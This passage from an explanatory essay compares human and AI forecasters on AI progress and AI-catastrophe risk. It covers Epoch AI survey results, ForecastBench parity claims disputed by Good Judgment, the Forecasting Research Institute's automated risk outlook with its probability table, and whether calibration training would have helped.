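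Another group did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and its posts on X. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also very close on a test of machine-learning research, but they overestimated the result on a test of software engineering, predicting 88% when it was 80.9%. Their worst benchmark error was on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

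These people followed AI closely and had to look only a year ahead, which probably explains much of their success. But they underestimated the combined revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

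Three-quarters of the forecasters thought that AI able to outdo humans at every task had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their good benchmark forecasts give that belief little support. Within the group, people who expected such AI by 2030 forecast no better than people who expected it later.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have themselves become skilled forecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still beat the best language models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question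 into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often involve one-off events.

Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also points out that one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that reliably beat the market price. But the superforecasters' median did not reliably beat it either.

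Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which uses AI models to forecast the risk of AI catastrophe and repeats the forecasts every week. According to the institute, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the models' answers. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

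The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. They appear here beside the human medians for the same event, a catastrophe that AI causes and that kills about 10% of humanity or more:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
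| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The two groups contain different people, so the panel's lower figures do not show that experts have become less worried since 2022. The models' median for 2050 is three times the panel's, but their individual estimates vary widely. Opus 5 gave 1.5%, which is below the panel's figure, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Taking the median does not correct a mistake that all four models make, and models trained on similar text may well share mistakes.

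### Whether machines' skill carries over

There is little evidence yet that AI models' forecasting skill transfers to AI catastrophe any better than people's does. The models' record comes from questions that resolve soon, and nobody has scored them on disasters of this size. A model can use market prices to forecast a share price or an election, but no market price for the end of civilisation is reliable enough to copy. A model that searches the web can, however, easily find the estimates that people have published.

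AI forecasters also seem to have trouble predicting AI progress, as human forecasters do. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some experts he consulted doubt that AI progress is especially hard to forecast. Their doubt is reasonable if forecasters' errors all come from the same surprise. But estimates of catastrophe also depend on how fast AI is expected to progress. In the Automated AI Risk Outlook, each model's forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that capabilities would reach the top quarter of its expectations within six months.

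Models also have difficulty with conditional questions, such as how likely a disaster would be if governments adopted a certain safeguard. When the institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Newer models have probably improved, though the experts Alexander spoke to still rated them below top superforecasters.

Machines have a large advantage over human forecasters in that researchers can test them far more often. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study their conditional forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows. A model can forecast thousands of these games without tiring. This could show whether it can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, at least in the game. No human tournament has had enough questions to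 test that.

### Would calibration training have helped?

Combining many people's forecasts should remove most of the random error, and it evidently did so across the tournament's 38 questions. The combined forecasts of AI benchmarks were still too low, so the errors about AI progress do not look random.

The superforecasters were clearly too confident that the olympiad gold medal would take longer. If a calibration course had shrunk their odds towards even, using the power of 0.8 from the earlier example, their 2.3% for the gold medal would have become 4.7%. Their average for the four benchmark outcomes would have risen from 9.7% to about 14%, while the experts' average was 24.6% without any adjustment. Lower confidence would have reduced the penalty for being wrong, but the superforecasters would still have thought rapid progress unlikely.

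Tournament training might even have made this error worse. If forecasters had followed its advice about comparison classes by asking how often computers had won olympiad medals, they would have started with a probability of zero. The useful comparison was the recent rate of improvement, and choosing it required some knowledge of the subject.

Todd's account of his mistakes suggests that he, too, lacked knowledge of the field. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, but he had thought of it as closer to going from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts after that were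 more accurate. He learned this from results in the field and could not have learned it from a general-knowledge quiz.

Practice at giving ranges would probably have helped Todd somewhat. The outcomes of two of his five formal forecasts fell outside his ranges, and Hubbard's course made the Canadian analysts' ranges much wider. A wider range for FrontierMath could have shown readers that 94% was possible by the end of 2026, even if Todd's central forecast had stayed at 32%.
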